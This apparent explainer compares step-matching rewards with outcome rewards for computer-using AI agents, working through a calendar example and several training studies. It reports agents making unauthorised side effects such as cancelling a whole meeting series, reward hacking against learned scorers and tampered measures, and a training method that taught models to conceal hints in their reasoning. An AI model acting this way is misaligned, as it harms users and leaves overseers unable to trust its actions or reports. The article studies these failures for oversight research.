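# Rewarding AI agents for human-like steps or for results: what each choice does for oversight and performance

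## The choice between rewarding human-like steps and rewarding results

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, in software or in the physical world. Many current agents use a computer much as an office worker does. A language model is given an instruction and a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a line of typing, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it ends the task or runs out of steps. These agents have become capable. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks in which a script checks what the agent has produced at the end.

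Developers train agents partly with rewards, which are scores for what the agent did, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A developer can reward the agent at every step for doing what a human demonstrator did at that point, or reward it only for reaching the goal. Defenders of rewarding human-like steps expect it to produce agents that people can oversee. Critics expect it to produce weaker agents, and they doubt that the oversight gained is worth the loss in performance.

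### How reward becomes behaviour

A policy is the rule, in practice the trained model, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *GUI-Libra*, a study of training agents for websites and phone apps, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \ell, h_t, o_t)$, the probability that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ at step $t$, given the instruction $\ell$, the history $h_t$ of earlier screens and actions, and the current observation $o_t$, usually a screenshot. The history matters because a screenshot shows only part of the computer's state. A route (technical papers say "trajectory") is the whole sequence of actions, and a demonstration is a recorded route by someone who completed the task. The demonstrator can be another model, but below it is a person unless stated otherwise.

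In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm that Yang and colleagues use, gives each attempt $k$ in a group an "advantage"

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $r_k$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage raises the probability of the actions in that attempt and a negative one lowers it. Some versions add a penalty for drifting far from a reference model. Otherwise, everything the algorithm learns about whether an attempt was good has to pass through the number $r_k$.

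An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished task passes a check. *ENVS* (2026), a method for training desktop agents, uses the simplest form, giving 1 if the completed route satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not. A zero at the end of a long task doesn't show which action went wrong. Step rewards address this by scoring each action and adding up the scores. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever an automatic checker exists, while step rewards give denser feedback but take more work to collect and are easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly.

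A matching reward is a step reward that is high when the agent's action agrees with the reference action, the one recorded in the demonstration at that step. Designers measure agreement in several ways, some of which give partial credit for a near miss. Exact agreement is the simplest case and is enough to show why the choice of reward matters.

### One meeting, four routes

A user asks an agent to cancel next week's occurrence of a weekly team meeting. A colleague has already demonstrated the task by clicking through the calendar. The agent could do it in at least four ways.

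| Route | What the agent does | Outcome reward | Exact matching reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clicks forward to next week, opens the meeting, clicks "delete", chooses "this event only", exactly as the demonstrator did | Full | Full |
| B | Finds the meeting through the search box, then deletes that one event | Full | Part |
| C | Sends one command to the calendar's programming interface, naming the single occurrence | Full | None |
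| D | Deletes the whole series, then recreates all the other meetings | Full | Part |

The outcome check here is a script that reads the finished calendar and confirms that next week's slot is empty and the other meetings have not moved. All four routes pass. But Route D sends every attendee a cancellation of the entire series, followed by many new invitations. This is a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes that the task did not call for and the user did not authorise.

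Under the GRPO formula, if the agent tries each route once, all four rewards are 1 and every advantage is 0, so training does not steer the policy away from Route D. If the agent makes a fifth attempt and fails, the mean falls to 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of about 0.5 and the failure about −2. Training then makes Route D more likely, to the same degree as Route A.

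The strictest possible matching reward gives 1 to a route identical to the demonstration and 0 to any other. Under this reward, Route A in the original four attempts has an advantage of about 1.73, and the other three routes have about −0.58 each. This design has the benefit of steering the policy away from the route that spams the team, but the drawback of steering it away just as strongly from the two harmless routes, which use a search box and an interface command.

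Scoring step by step reduces the penalty but does not rank the routes by harm, because a matching reward measures only similarity to the demonstration. Route D can match the demonstrator's first three clicks and differ only at the last menu, where it picks "all events". Route C shares no steps with the demonstration but does exactly what the user wanted.

Something close to Route D does happen. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, and illustrates its method with an agent that cancels the requested occurrence of a meeting and then cancels the series as well. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made a change the user had not authorised. Ambiguous requests account for much of that, since there the right move was to ask first; on the unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%. (These are finished commercial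 and open models, so the numbers show how often the problem occurs and not which kind of reward produced it.)

The benchmark also shows that a grader can catch Route D without matching the agent's steps to a human's. Its grader compares every change the agent made with a list of changes the user authorised. If the list contained one deletion, Routes A, B and C would pass and D would fail, whatever the demonstrator had clicked. Even an outcome check can cover more than a calendar script does. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a judge with access to the attendees' inboxes might well decide that Route D fails that test. Part of the dispute over rewarding results is therefore about how much information the check has.

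Rewarding an agent only for reproducing a demonstrator's clicks would train it not to send commands straight to programming interfaces, even where that is cheaper and works about as well. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 729 tasks across three business platforms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, agents that sent commands succeeded on 72.7% of tasks at an average of $0.56 per task, while agents that clicked through web pages succeeded on 72.2% at $3.29.

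### Three claims for human-like steps, two against

The safety case for human-like steps contains three claims, and each could hold without the others.

One claim for rewarding human-like steps is that an overseer, the person or automated monitor who watches, approves or reviews the work, can follow the record of what the agent does. Agents trained on reward alone sometimes behave strangely. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) point to game-playing agents that shake and spin for no visible reason, which they regard as a problem for interpretability and trust. In language models, the written reasoning can be strange too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct final answers in a fixed format but left free in how it reasoned, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes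 mixed English with Chinese.

Predictability is a separate claim, namely that an observer who knows the goal can foresee the agent's next actions and so notice a departure early enough to stop it. Route C, for example, leaves a single-line record that anyone familiar with the interface can follow, but an observer waiting for a click on "next week" would not have predicted it.

The remaining safety claim is that an agent which keeps to human routes will avoid side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that side effects arise because a designer who specifies one task and leaves out the rest of the environment has implicitly expressed indifference to everything left out. A demonstration can supply some of the missing information. The colleague who deleted a single event presumably didn't want to bother the whole team, and the clicks reflect that even though nobody wrote it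 down. Agents do not reliably show such restraint unprompted. In the tests that *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes, strong agents put visible completion of the task first, in one case filling the computer's storage to the last byte and risking a crash. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people are not always benign, and that a system which learns to imitate them can also absorb their harmful behaviour and goals. That warning mainly concerns models that learn from vast amounts of human text. A few thousand vetted calendar demonstrations are much safer to learn from, though an agent can still pick up careless habits from a careless demonstrator.

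There are two objections to this. The first is that an agent rewarded for copying people cannot get much better than they are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, with gains mostly from carrying out human actions faster and more consistently. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same argument about reasoning, whose quality it describes as "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". DeepSeek's researchers therefore left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained. During training, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the same training run also produced the readability problem.

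The other objection is that matching penalizes good alternatives. Several actions on a given screen may advance the task, but the data can confirm only the one the demonstrator took, a problem Yang and colleagues call partial verifiability. A valid alternative, such as opening the search box in Route B, therefore counts as an error.

These objections need different remedies. A more expert demonstrator would raise the limit on the agent's skill but leave Route B unrewarded. Recording ten colleagues instead of one would probably get Route B rewarded, since somebody in ten uses the search box, but the agent would still learn only what those ten people know how to do. Keeping an agent human-like may also reduce its performance only modestly in some settings. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues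 (2026) restricted a simulated robot hand to movements learned from people, while still rewarding it for results. It succeeded in 61% of attempts on average, compared with 68% for the same algorithm without the restriction.

### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Much of the safety case goes back to an argument about AI in general, which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made in an April 2022 post titled "Supervise process, not outcomes". They worked at Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those that people build from understandable sub-tasks and supervise step by step to those that developers optimise as a whole for a final result. They used the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in process. Engineers expected it to work before anyone had seen it work, because its modules and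 deployment plan were well understood.

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for rewarding process rather than results. The practical reason is that many important tasks have no usable outcome data. Nobody can train a model to forecast thirty years ahead by waiting thirty years for each reward, so judging its steps is the only option. The safety reason is that rewarding results can lead to reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Designers cannot write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they measure whether things seem good instead. For a capable enough optimiser, it will eventually be easier to corrupt that measure than to do the job, for instance by tampering with sensors or institutions. There is no final measure to corrupt if people instead accept each component because they understand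 why it will do its part.

They openly acknowledged the weakness of process-based systems, which is that training a system end to end will almost always improve its score on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already beaten the structured ones. A reader commented on the post that whoever maintained a process-based system would feel strong pressure to optimise it for results, and asked why they would resist. The capped-skill objection is a version of the same worry, since developers have a reason to stop copying human steps if doing so lowers performance.

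The argument for supervising an agent's process does not require the agent to repeat a particular person's clicks. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote of supervising sub-tasks with demonstrations and feedback, so copying was one of two methods. In their example of copying, they suggested that a process-based business adviser would imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. That examination provides a judgement that the actions are sound. A recorded demonstration shows what someone did but not why, so a reward for matching it supervises the process without necessarily including anyone's judgement that the process is sound.

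Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first careful experiment comparing the two methods in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, training language models at DeepMind on grade-school mathematics. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions and a model trained only on whether its answers were correct got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 11.4% of the imitator's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's, although the human raters disagreed enough that the two models' ranges overlap.

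For the other method, the researchers asked people to mark the first major mistake in model-written solutions, defined as a false statement or a step that would have to be undone before the solution could succeed. An unusual but sound step therefore counts as correct. A second model learned to predict these judgements, and when the researchers used it to choose among the imitator's solutions, the share with a faulty step fell to 3.5%. A selector trained only on final answers lowered the share to 4.4%, so most of the reduction does not depend on human judgements of steps.

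The annotators in that study had a reference solution while judging. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a larger study at OpenAI, gave its labellers the final answers but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one path. The resulting process reward model, which scores individual steps, picked a correct solution for 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. Judging steps on their merits therefore improved results here, without requiring solutions to follow a demonstrator's route. Both models only ranked solutions that another model had already written; the study did not use them to train that model by reinforcement learning.

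Mathematics is also an easy domain for this comparison because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right steps. In the calendar example, Route D's bad step doesn't affect anything the script checks. Work on computer-using agents has nevertheless begun to reward individual steps. *PRO-CUA* (2026) trains web agents on a judging model's scores for each proposed action, whereas earlier methods needed successful routes or a single correct action to match. A competent judge of steps would accept the search box and the interface command but object to the choice of "all events", provided the judge knew how that menu item affects other people's inboxes. Approval rewards, which are based on an overseer's judgement of a step before its consequences are known, build on this idea.

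## How agreement with a demonstration becomes a step reward

A matching reward doesn't need a judge that understands the task, because a short program can compare the agent's action with the one recorded in the demonstration. It also doesn't need live software, because the agent can train on stored screenshots, where a wrong click has no consequences. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* that one step in a real graphical interface takes about half a second to two seconds, and that an untrained agent experimenting on a real computer could delete data or send emails. Training on screenshots is therefore faster and safer, whether or not the finished agent behaves like a person.

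Developers can also train on demonstrations without a reward, using supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every word in the recorded output, including any recorded reasoning. With a matching reward, the model writes its own output and a program scores part of it. Many developers use both methods, fine-tuning first so that the agent already produces sensible actions for the program to compare with the demonstrated ones.

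### Comparing clicks and typed text

In GUI-Libra, the system that Yang and colleagues built, the agent writes some reasoning and then a structured action, which gives an action type (such as "click" or "write"), any text to type and the coordinates of any click. The score for the action is a product of three factors, each of them 0 or 1:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = r_{\text{act}} \times r_{\text{val}} \times r_{\text{g}}.$$

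The factor $r_{\text{act}}$ is 1 if the action type matches the reference action, $r_{\text{val}}$ is 1 if the typed text is close enough to the demonstrator's, and $r_{\text{g}}$ is 1 if the click lands inside a box around the item the demonstrator clicked. The full step reward is $0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{acc}}$, where $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format.

"Close enough" means a word-level F1 above 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that appear in the demonstrator's text and the share of the demonstrator's words that appear in the agent's. This threshold allows harmless differences in wording, but it can also allow serious errors. If the demonstrator typed "team meeting 4 May" and the agent types "team meeting 5 May", three of the four words match, so F1 is 0.75 and the agent gets full credit despite the wrong date.

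Because the factors multiply, a single mismatch cuts the reward to 0.1. Other designs give partial credit. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains web agents for office software. It gives 1 if the action type and parameters are both right, or 0.1 if only the type is right, plus 0.1 for correct format. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a phone agent and gives 0.1 for correct format, 0.4 more for the right type and 0.5 more for an exact match. A correctly formatted click on the wrong button therefore earns 0.1 in GUI-Libra, 0.2 in WorkForceAgent-R1 and 0.5 in UI-S1.

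To score the calendar task, the program shows the agent the demonstrator's four screens in turn and compares its action on each with the demonstrator's. The agent can't follow a different route to the end. An agent that prefers Route B clicks the search box on the first screen, but the second screen still shows next week's calendar, where it opens the meeting as the demonstrator did.

| Route | Agent's actions on the four recorded screens | Yang and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
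|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Matches all four | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| B | Clicks the search box on the first, matches the rest | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | Sends a command on every screen | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | Matches three, clicks "all events" on the last | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The row for Route C assumes that the designer allows commands. None of GUI-Libra's 13 action types is a command, so Route C would probably fail the format check there too. Routes B and D get the same score under all three rules, although only Route D spams the team. Their scores would stay equal even if the amount of partial credit changed, because each route has exactly one click in the wrong place.

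### How the score changes the policy

Yang and colleagues apply GRPO, the training algorithm introduced earlier, to one recorded screen at a time. The agent proposes eight actions for the screen, and GRPO compares their rewards. Suppose that on the last menu six of the eight proposals click "this event only", for a reward of 1, and two click "all events", for 0.1. Subtracting the mean of 0.775 from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.39 gives the matching clicks an advantage of about 0.58 and the others about −1.73.

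The algorithm then multiplies each proposal's advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and adjusts the model to make the sum of these products as large as possible. It gives no further credit once the ratio has moved beyond a set limit. If the limit is a 20% change and the model previously chose "all events" 25% of the time, a single round of updates gains nothing from lowering that probability below 20%, though later rounds can lower it further.

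Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, partial credit makes no difference when a group contains only two different scores. Scores of 1 and 0.5 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0.1. Partial credit does matter when there are three different scores. Suppose six proposals match the demonstration, one clicks "all events", and one selects "this event only" with the keyboard. UI-S1's step scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Under the same formula, the click that cancels the whole series has an advantage of −1.02, while the keyboard press that does what the user wanted has −2.27. A designer who wants to encourage near misses has to decide what counts as near, and in this case sharing an action type with the demonstration is a poor measure.

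### Credit for similar text

The rules above treat an action as a few fields in a form. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, needed a score for actions that consist of free text, such as a few lines of algebra or a terminal command. They use the similarity ratio

$$R = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the agent's text and the reference text. To find $M$, a program locates the longest unbroken stretch that the two texts share, then searches for further shared stretches to the left and right of it, and adds up their lengths. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0. Output in the wrong format gets −1.

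If the reference is "delete this event only", the text "delete all events" shares two stretches of characters with it, "delete" with the space after it and "event" with the space before it, so $M$ is 13. The two texts have 39 characters in total, which gives $R = 26/39$, or about 0.67. The phrase "cancel one occurrence" means the same as the reference but shares only scattered letters with it, so it scores 0.23.

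A similarity score is crude, but it helps with problems that the model never solves. When every attempt fails, an outcome reward gives all of them 0, so GRPO can't learn from them. Their similarity scores usually still differ. Deng and colleagues took 1,000 hard mathematics questions with solutions by the model DeepSeek R1, set some aside for validation, cut the solutions into steps, and trained a small 7-billion-parameter model to write each step from the previous ones. The table gives its average score on competition-level mathematics tests after different kinds of training.

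| Training on the same questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Step similarity reward | 27.6 |
| Step similarity reward, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Training with the similarity reward first and the outcome reward afterwards gave the best result, so the two designs can work as successive stages. The similarity reward's lead over the outcome reward is modest and depends on discarding questions where the attempts' scores barely differ. Without that filter, the similarity reward averaged 24.7. The average also includes tests on which the model answered each question only once, and one question on an AIME competition paper is worth 3.3 points. On the three tests where the researchers averaged 32 answers per question, the similarity reward clearly beat the outcome reward on one, by 13.2 to 11.1,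 and trailed it slightly on the other two.

The coding results are stronger. Deng and colleagues took 5,000 bug-fixing sessions by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rewarded another 7-billion-parameter model for issuing similar commands. Given the right files to edit, the model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 5.8% before training and 8.4% for a fine-tuned version of the same starting model. They did not compare this method with outcome training, which is hard to run on such tasks because checking each fix is slow.

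### Putting the agent back on the recorded route

A weakness of scoring stored steps one at a time is that the agent sees the demonstrator's history during training but its own history in use. One odd click can take it to a screen that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Hu and colleagues note that, in the worst case, an imitator's losses grow with the square of the task's length.

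Lu and colleagues found that ordinary step matching raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate only from 14.9% to 15.7% on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in a working phone environment. On a set of web tasks, it lowered the rate from 28.8% to 19.8%.

Their remedy is to simulate a live attempt with the recording. The agent acts on the first recorded screen, and its action and reasoning go into its history. If the action matches the reference action, the program shows the next recorded screen, since that is roughly what the action would have produced. If it doesn't match, the recording can't show what would have followed, so the program applies a "patch" by replacing the agent's action in the history with the reference action, then moves on to the next recorded screen. Once the agent has used up its allowance of patches, the next mismatch ends the attempt. An agent that starts on Route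 B clicks the search box, loses reward for it, and continues with a history in which it clicked "next week".

UI-S1 also gives each action a share of the rewards that follow it. The return for step $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t_{\text{end}}} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the sum runs up to and including the next mismatch. On Route A the first click has a return of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875$. On Route D the last reward is only 0.5, so the first click has about 1.81. A little of the blame for the wrong menu choice therefore reaches clicks that were perfectly good.

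With this procedure the model succeeded on 30.4% of the AndroidWorld tasks, and on 34.0% when the researchers first fine-tuned it on demonstrations. Fine-tuning alone reached 21.7%. The 12-point gain reported in the abstract is measured from 22.0%, the untrained model's score with a different prompt. Success was 30.0% with no patches allowed, 34.0% with one patch per attempt, and 34.5% with unlimited patches. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the agent work with its own history and giving it credit for later steps.

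The same change improved measurement. Across the models that Lu and colleagues compared, step accuracy on recorded histories explained 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld success. A score that keeps the agent's own history and stops at the first mismatch explained 93%. Agreement with a demonstration can therefore be a good predictor of whether an agent will finish a task, provided that the test keeps the agent's own earlier outputs in the history.

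### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Every method so far needs a reference action for the screen in front of the agent. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a different approach. It fits a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores better than the agent's, and that function can then score actions in situations that no demonstration covers. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, writes the problem as a contest:

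$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\pi$ is the agent's, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. The maximisation finds the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the agent, and the minimisation then changes the agent to reduce that separation.

Training alternates between a process reward model and the agent. The agent attempts some tasks, and the reward model learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. It assigns each action a long-run value $Q(s,a)$ and classifies a step by $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, the value of the action minus the discounted value of the action the agent would take next. Reinforcement learning then moves the agent towards actions with high $Q$, and the cycle repeats with fresh attempts. The reward model is learned without anyone labelling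 steps or checking outcomes.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. An agent trained by supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations succeeded in 63.4% of unfamiliar games. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained on the inferred reward reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, close to the demonstrator's 91.0%. Choudhury attributes the difference to the second agent having learned by interacting with the game, while the fine-tuned agent struggles to recover once it leaves a demonstrated route. An agent trained on outcomes alone reached only 73.9% after one round but 88.1% after three, so the demonstrations sped up learning without leading to a better agent.

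The score such a reward would give each calendar route depends on the data. The classifier counts all of the agent's own steps as negative examples, including those that worked. If no demonstrator ever used the search box, the classifier could easily learn to treat searching as a sign of the agent. If several demonstrators used it, Route B might score well even on screens where nobody had searched before.

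An agent can also exploit a learned scorer. In a related experiment, Choudhury trained an agent against a process reward model built from outcomes. The model's scores kept rising while the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70%. A fixed comparison with a recording probably leaves less room for this reward hacking, since a full score usually means the agent did something a successful demonstrator did.

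### Comparing situations instead of actions

A reward can also ignore actions altogether and depend on whether the agent reaches situations like the demonstrator's. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, compare several versions. The simplest is

$$\hat r(s_t) = -\min_{s^e \in \tau^e} \text{Dist}(s_t, s^e),$$

the negative distance from the agent's situation $s_t$ to the nearest situation $s^e$ anywhere in the demonstration $\tau^e$. A second version compares the agent only with the part of the demonstration at the same stage of the task. More elaborate versions use optimal transport, which pairs up the situations in two whole routes at the lowest total distance.

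For the calendar task, the scores would depend on what counts as a situation. If it is a screenshot, Route B loses reward because the page of search results doesn't resemble anything in the recording. If it is the contents of the calendar, Routes A, B and C score alike because they all go straight from the original calendar to the same calendar with one meeting removed. Route D loses reward because it passes through a calendar with no team meetings. Comparing calendar contents is the only scoring method in this section that would reliably separate Route D from Route B, though it would still miss the cancellations sent to the attendees.

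That application is hypothetical, because Dong and colleagues worked with simulated robots. When the agents learned from a fixed store of earlier movements, the choice of distance hardly mattered once the researchers tuned a strong learning algorithm. When the agents had to explore for themselves on nine robot-arm tasks, the simplest version never succeeded. An agent can score well without making progress by staying close to an early situation in the demonstration. Comparing the agent's movements with the demonstration stage by stage, and smoothing the rewards over time, raised the average success rate to 49%.

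Training on the true outcome averaged 21% on those nine tasks, because the agent never succeeded on several of them. But on the two tasks where outcome training worked well, it reached about 86% and beat every demonstration-based reward. As with Deng and colleagues' mathematics questions, demonstrations help most where an agent would rarely succeed on its own.

### The reasoning goes unscored

Part of the safety case is that an overseer can follow an agent's record, which for a language-model agent includes its written reasoning. The matching rewards of Yang, Zhuang, Lu, Deng and their colleagues check the reasoning only for correct format, if at all. Deng and colleagues chose this so that the model could develop its own way of thinking while its actions stayed close to the demonstrator's. Their results suggest a reason for this choice, since fine-tuning on R1's reasoning as well as its solutions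 made the model much worse.

Training can change an agent's reasoning even when the reward scores only its actions. In this version of GRPO, the update applies to the whole output, so any reasoning that came before a matching action becomes more likely, whether or not it is sound. An agent could learn to click exactly where a person clicked while giving reasons that have little to do with the click. This kind of matching reward helps make the agent's actions readable but does nothing directly to make its reasoning readable.

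Reasoning in the training data is not always a reliable record either. Yang and colleagues had a language model write detailed reasoning for actions already recorded. Lu and colleagues tried filling in the reasoning for patched steps by showing the model the correct action as a hint and telling it to conceal the hint. They did not use this method for their final agent, because patches with no reasoning worked about as well and cost less. The method would have trained the agent to present someone else's choice as its own conclusion, making its reasoning less trustworthy for overseers.

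### The demonstrator is often not a person

The safety case also assumes that the agent is matching people, but in several of these studies it was matching models or scripts. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the coding sessions. The demonstrator in ALFWorld was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from GPT-4o's feedback. Zhuang and colleagues used scripts that come with the test software. A new employee would look around an unfamiliar page before clicking, but these scripts don't need to because they already contain the solution to each task.

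Yang and colleagues started with a mixture of human and automatically labelled recordings, which models then altered. The model that wrote the reasoning also restated each action, and could replace it if there was good reason to. Another model tried ten times to predict each step, and the researchers dropped steps that it got right fewer than three times. Filtering made sense because roughly a fifth of the steps in one source dataset had the wrong action type or coordinates. But this filter would also remove correct human steps that the model rarely predicted, so the remaining data reflect human behaviour only as far as a model can predict it.

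A high matching score is therefore not evidence of human-like behaviour until someone has checked who or what produced the reference actions. The resulting agents may still behave much as people do, since language models learn from people. One of the Claude sessions, for example, opens by listing a project's Python files, as a programmer might.

An agent's own successes can also become training examples. Hu and colleagues describe two systems that use them, UI-TARS and Agent Q. UI-TARS, from ByteDance, stores its successful routes and reuses them when a whole batch of new attempts fails. Agent Q searches for routes that work and trains the agent to prefer them over failed ones, which raised a model's success rate on real booking websites from 18.6% to 81.7%. Neither system needs a matching reward, but a developer could use their successful routes as references for one. The developers who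 supplied the Claude sessions kept only those that ended in a correct fix. If a calendar script also selects demonstrations by outcome, Route D passes, and a matching reward would train the agent to cancel the whole series every time.

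## Why matching rewards punish valid alternatives

Even a careful demonstrator records only one action per screen, though many screens allow several good ones. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains desktop agents on recordings of people at work, describes an agent asked to reopen the last closed browser tab. In some runs it pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, and in others it went through the history menu, which takes many more steps. Both routes are correct, but if the demonstrator used the menu, GUI-Libra's matching reward gives the keyboard shortcut 0.1, the same as a click on an empty part of the page.

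### A match is evidence, a mismatch is not

Yang and colleagues define this problem, partial verifiability, formally. For a situation $s$, let $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ be the set of valid actions, meaning those that correctly advance the task, and let $\tilde a(s)$ be the member of that set that the demonstrator chose. The reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde a(s)\},$$

which is 1 if the agent's action $a$ is the demonstrated one and 0 otherwise. A reward is partially verifiable if a score of 1 guarantees that the action is valid, while a score of 0 leaves the question open.

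An action that scores 1 may still be invalid, because recordings contain errors and a loose comparison of typed text can reward a wrong date. Validity also depends on what counts as success. If success means passing a script that checks only the finished calendar, clicking "all events" on Route D is valid.

### From matching steps to finishing tasks

Developers often test an agent by measuring how frequently it picks the demonstrated action on recorded screens. Yang and colleagues prove a bound that relates this score to success in live use:

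$$J \;\geq\; 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta).$$

- $J$ is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.
- $M$ is the matching score, the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action on a recorded screen.
- $\eta$ is the average probability that it takes a valid alternative there. The recordings don't label alternatives, so nobody observes this number.
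- $C$ measures how far the agent's own situations differ from the recorded ones. For each situation and step, divide the probability that the agent is in that situation at that step by the situation's share of the recordings. $C$ is the largest such ratio.

The quantity $1 - M - \eta$ is therefore the average probability of an invalid action on a recorded screen. The proof assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, so the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the $H$ steps. Each term is at most $C$ times the average for the recorded screens, which gives the bound.

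The assumption about failures excludes an agent that runs out of steps while switching between two sound plans. A second assumption, that the agent never reaches a situation absent from the recordings, is more restrictive. On Route B, a live click on the search box opens a results page that the calendar recording doesn't contain, so $C$ is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does cover alternatives that lead back to a recorded screen, such as choosing "this event only" with the keyboard instead of the mouse.

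Even where it applies, the bound is loose. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a different screen. Each screen makes up a quarter of the recording, but an agent on the recorded route is certain to see it at the corresponding step, so $C$ is 4. If the agent takes an invalid action 3% of the time, the bound guarantees a success rate of only $1 - 4 \times 4 \times 0.03 = 52\%$, although the true rate would be about 89% if the errors were independent and each one fatal. With a limit of 20 steps and an average of 5% invalid actions, the guaranteed success rate is 0% even when $C$ is 1. The theorem is more useful for identifying why a matching score can differ from real success. The agent can drift away from recorded situations, or the unobserved share of valid alternatives can change.

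### A better score from a worse agent

Yang and colleagues illustrate the second danger with a single decision between three actions: the demonstrated action, an equally valid alternative, and one that causes failure.

| | Demonstrated action | Valid alternative | Invalid action | Matching score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second policy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

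On the first calendar screen, the demonstrated action could be clicking "next week", the valid alternative could be clicking the search box, and the invalid action could be closing the calendar. The second policy has twice the matching score of the first but fails half the time, so a developer who chose by matching score would choose the worse agent.

The example compares two policies but doesn't show that training leads from one to the other. A simple model of training is a policy with one adjustable number per action, updated in small steps on this screen alone. Training lowers the number for each unrewarded action in proportion to how often the agent tries it, so starting from the first policy, the number for the search box falls seven times as fast as the number for closing the calendar. At first, the search box loses probability, most of which goes to the demonstrated click and a little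 to closing the calendar. With more training, the probability of the demonstrated click approaches 1 and the probabilities of both other actions approach 0.

Matching eventually produces an agent that is reliable on familiar screens. But the agent has lost a method it could have used on a page where the "next week" button fails to load. Yang and colleagues argue that this loss of variety weakens recovery from mistakes, which matters more as tasks get longer.

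### What the problem costs in practice

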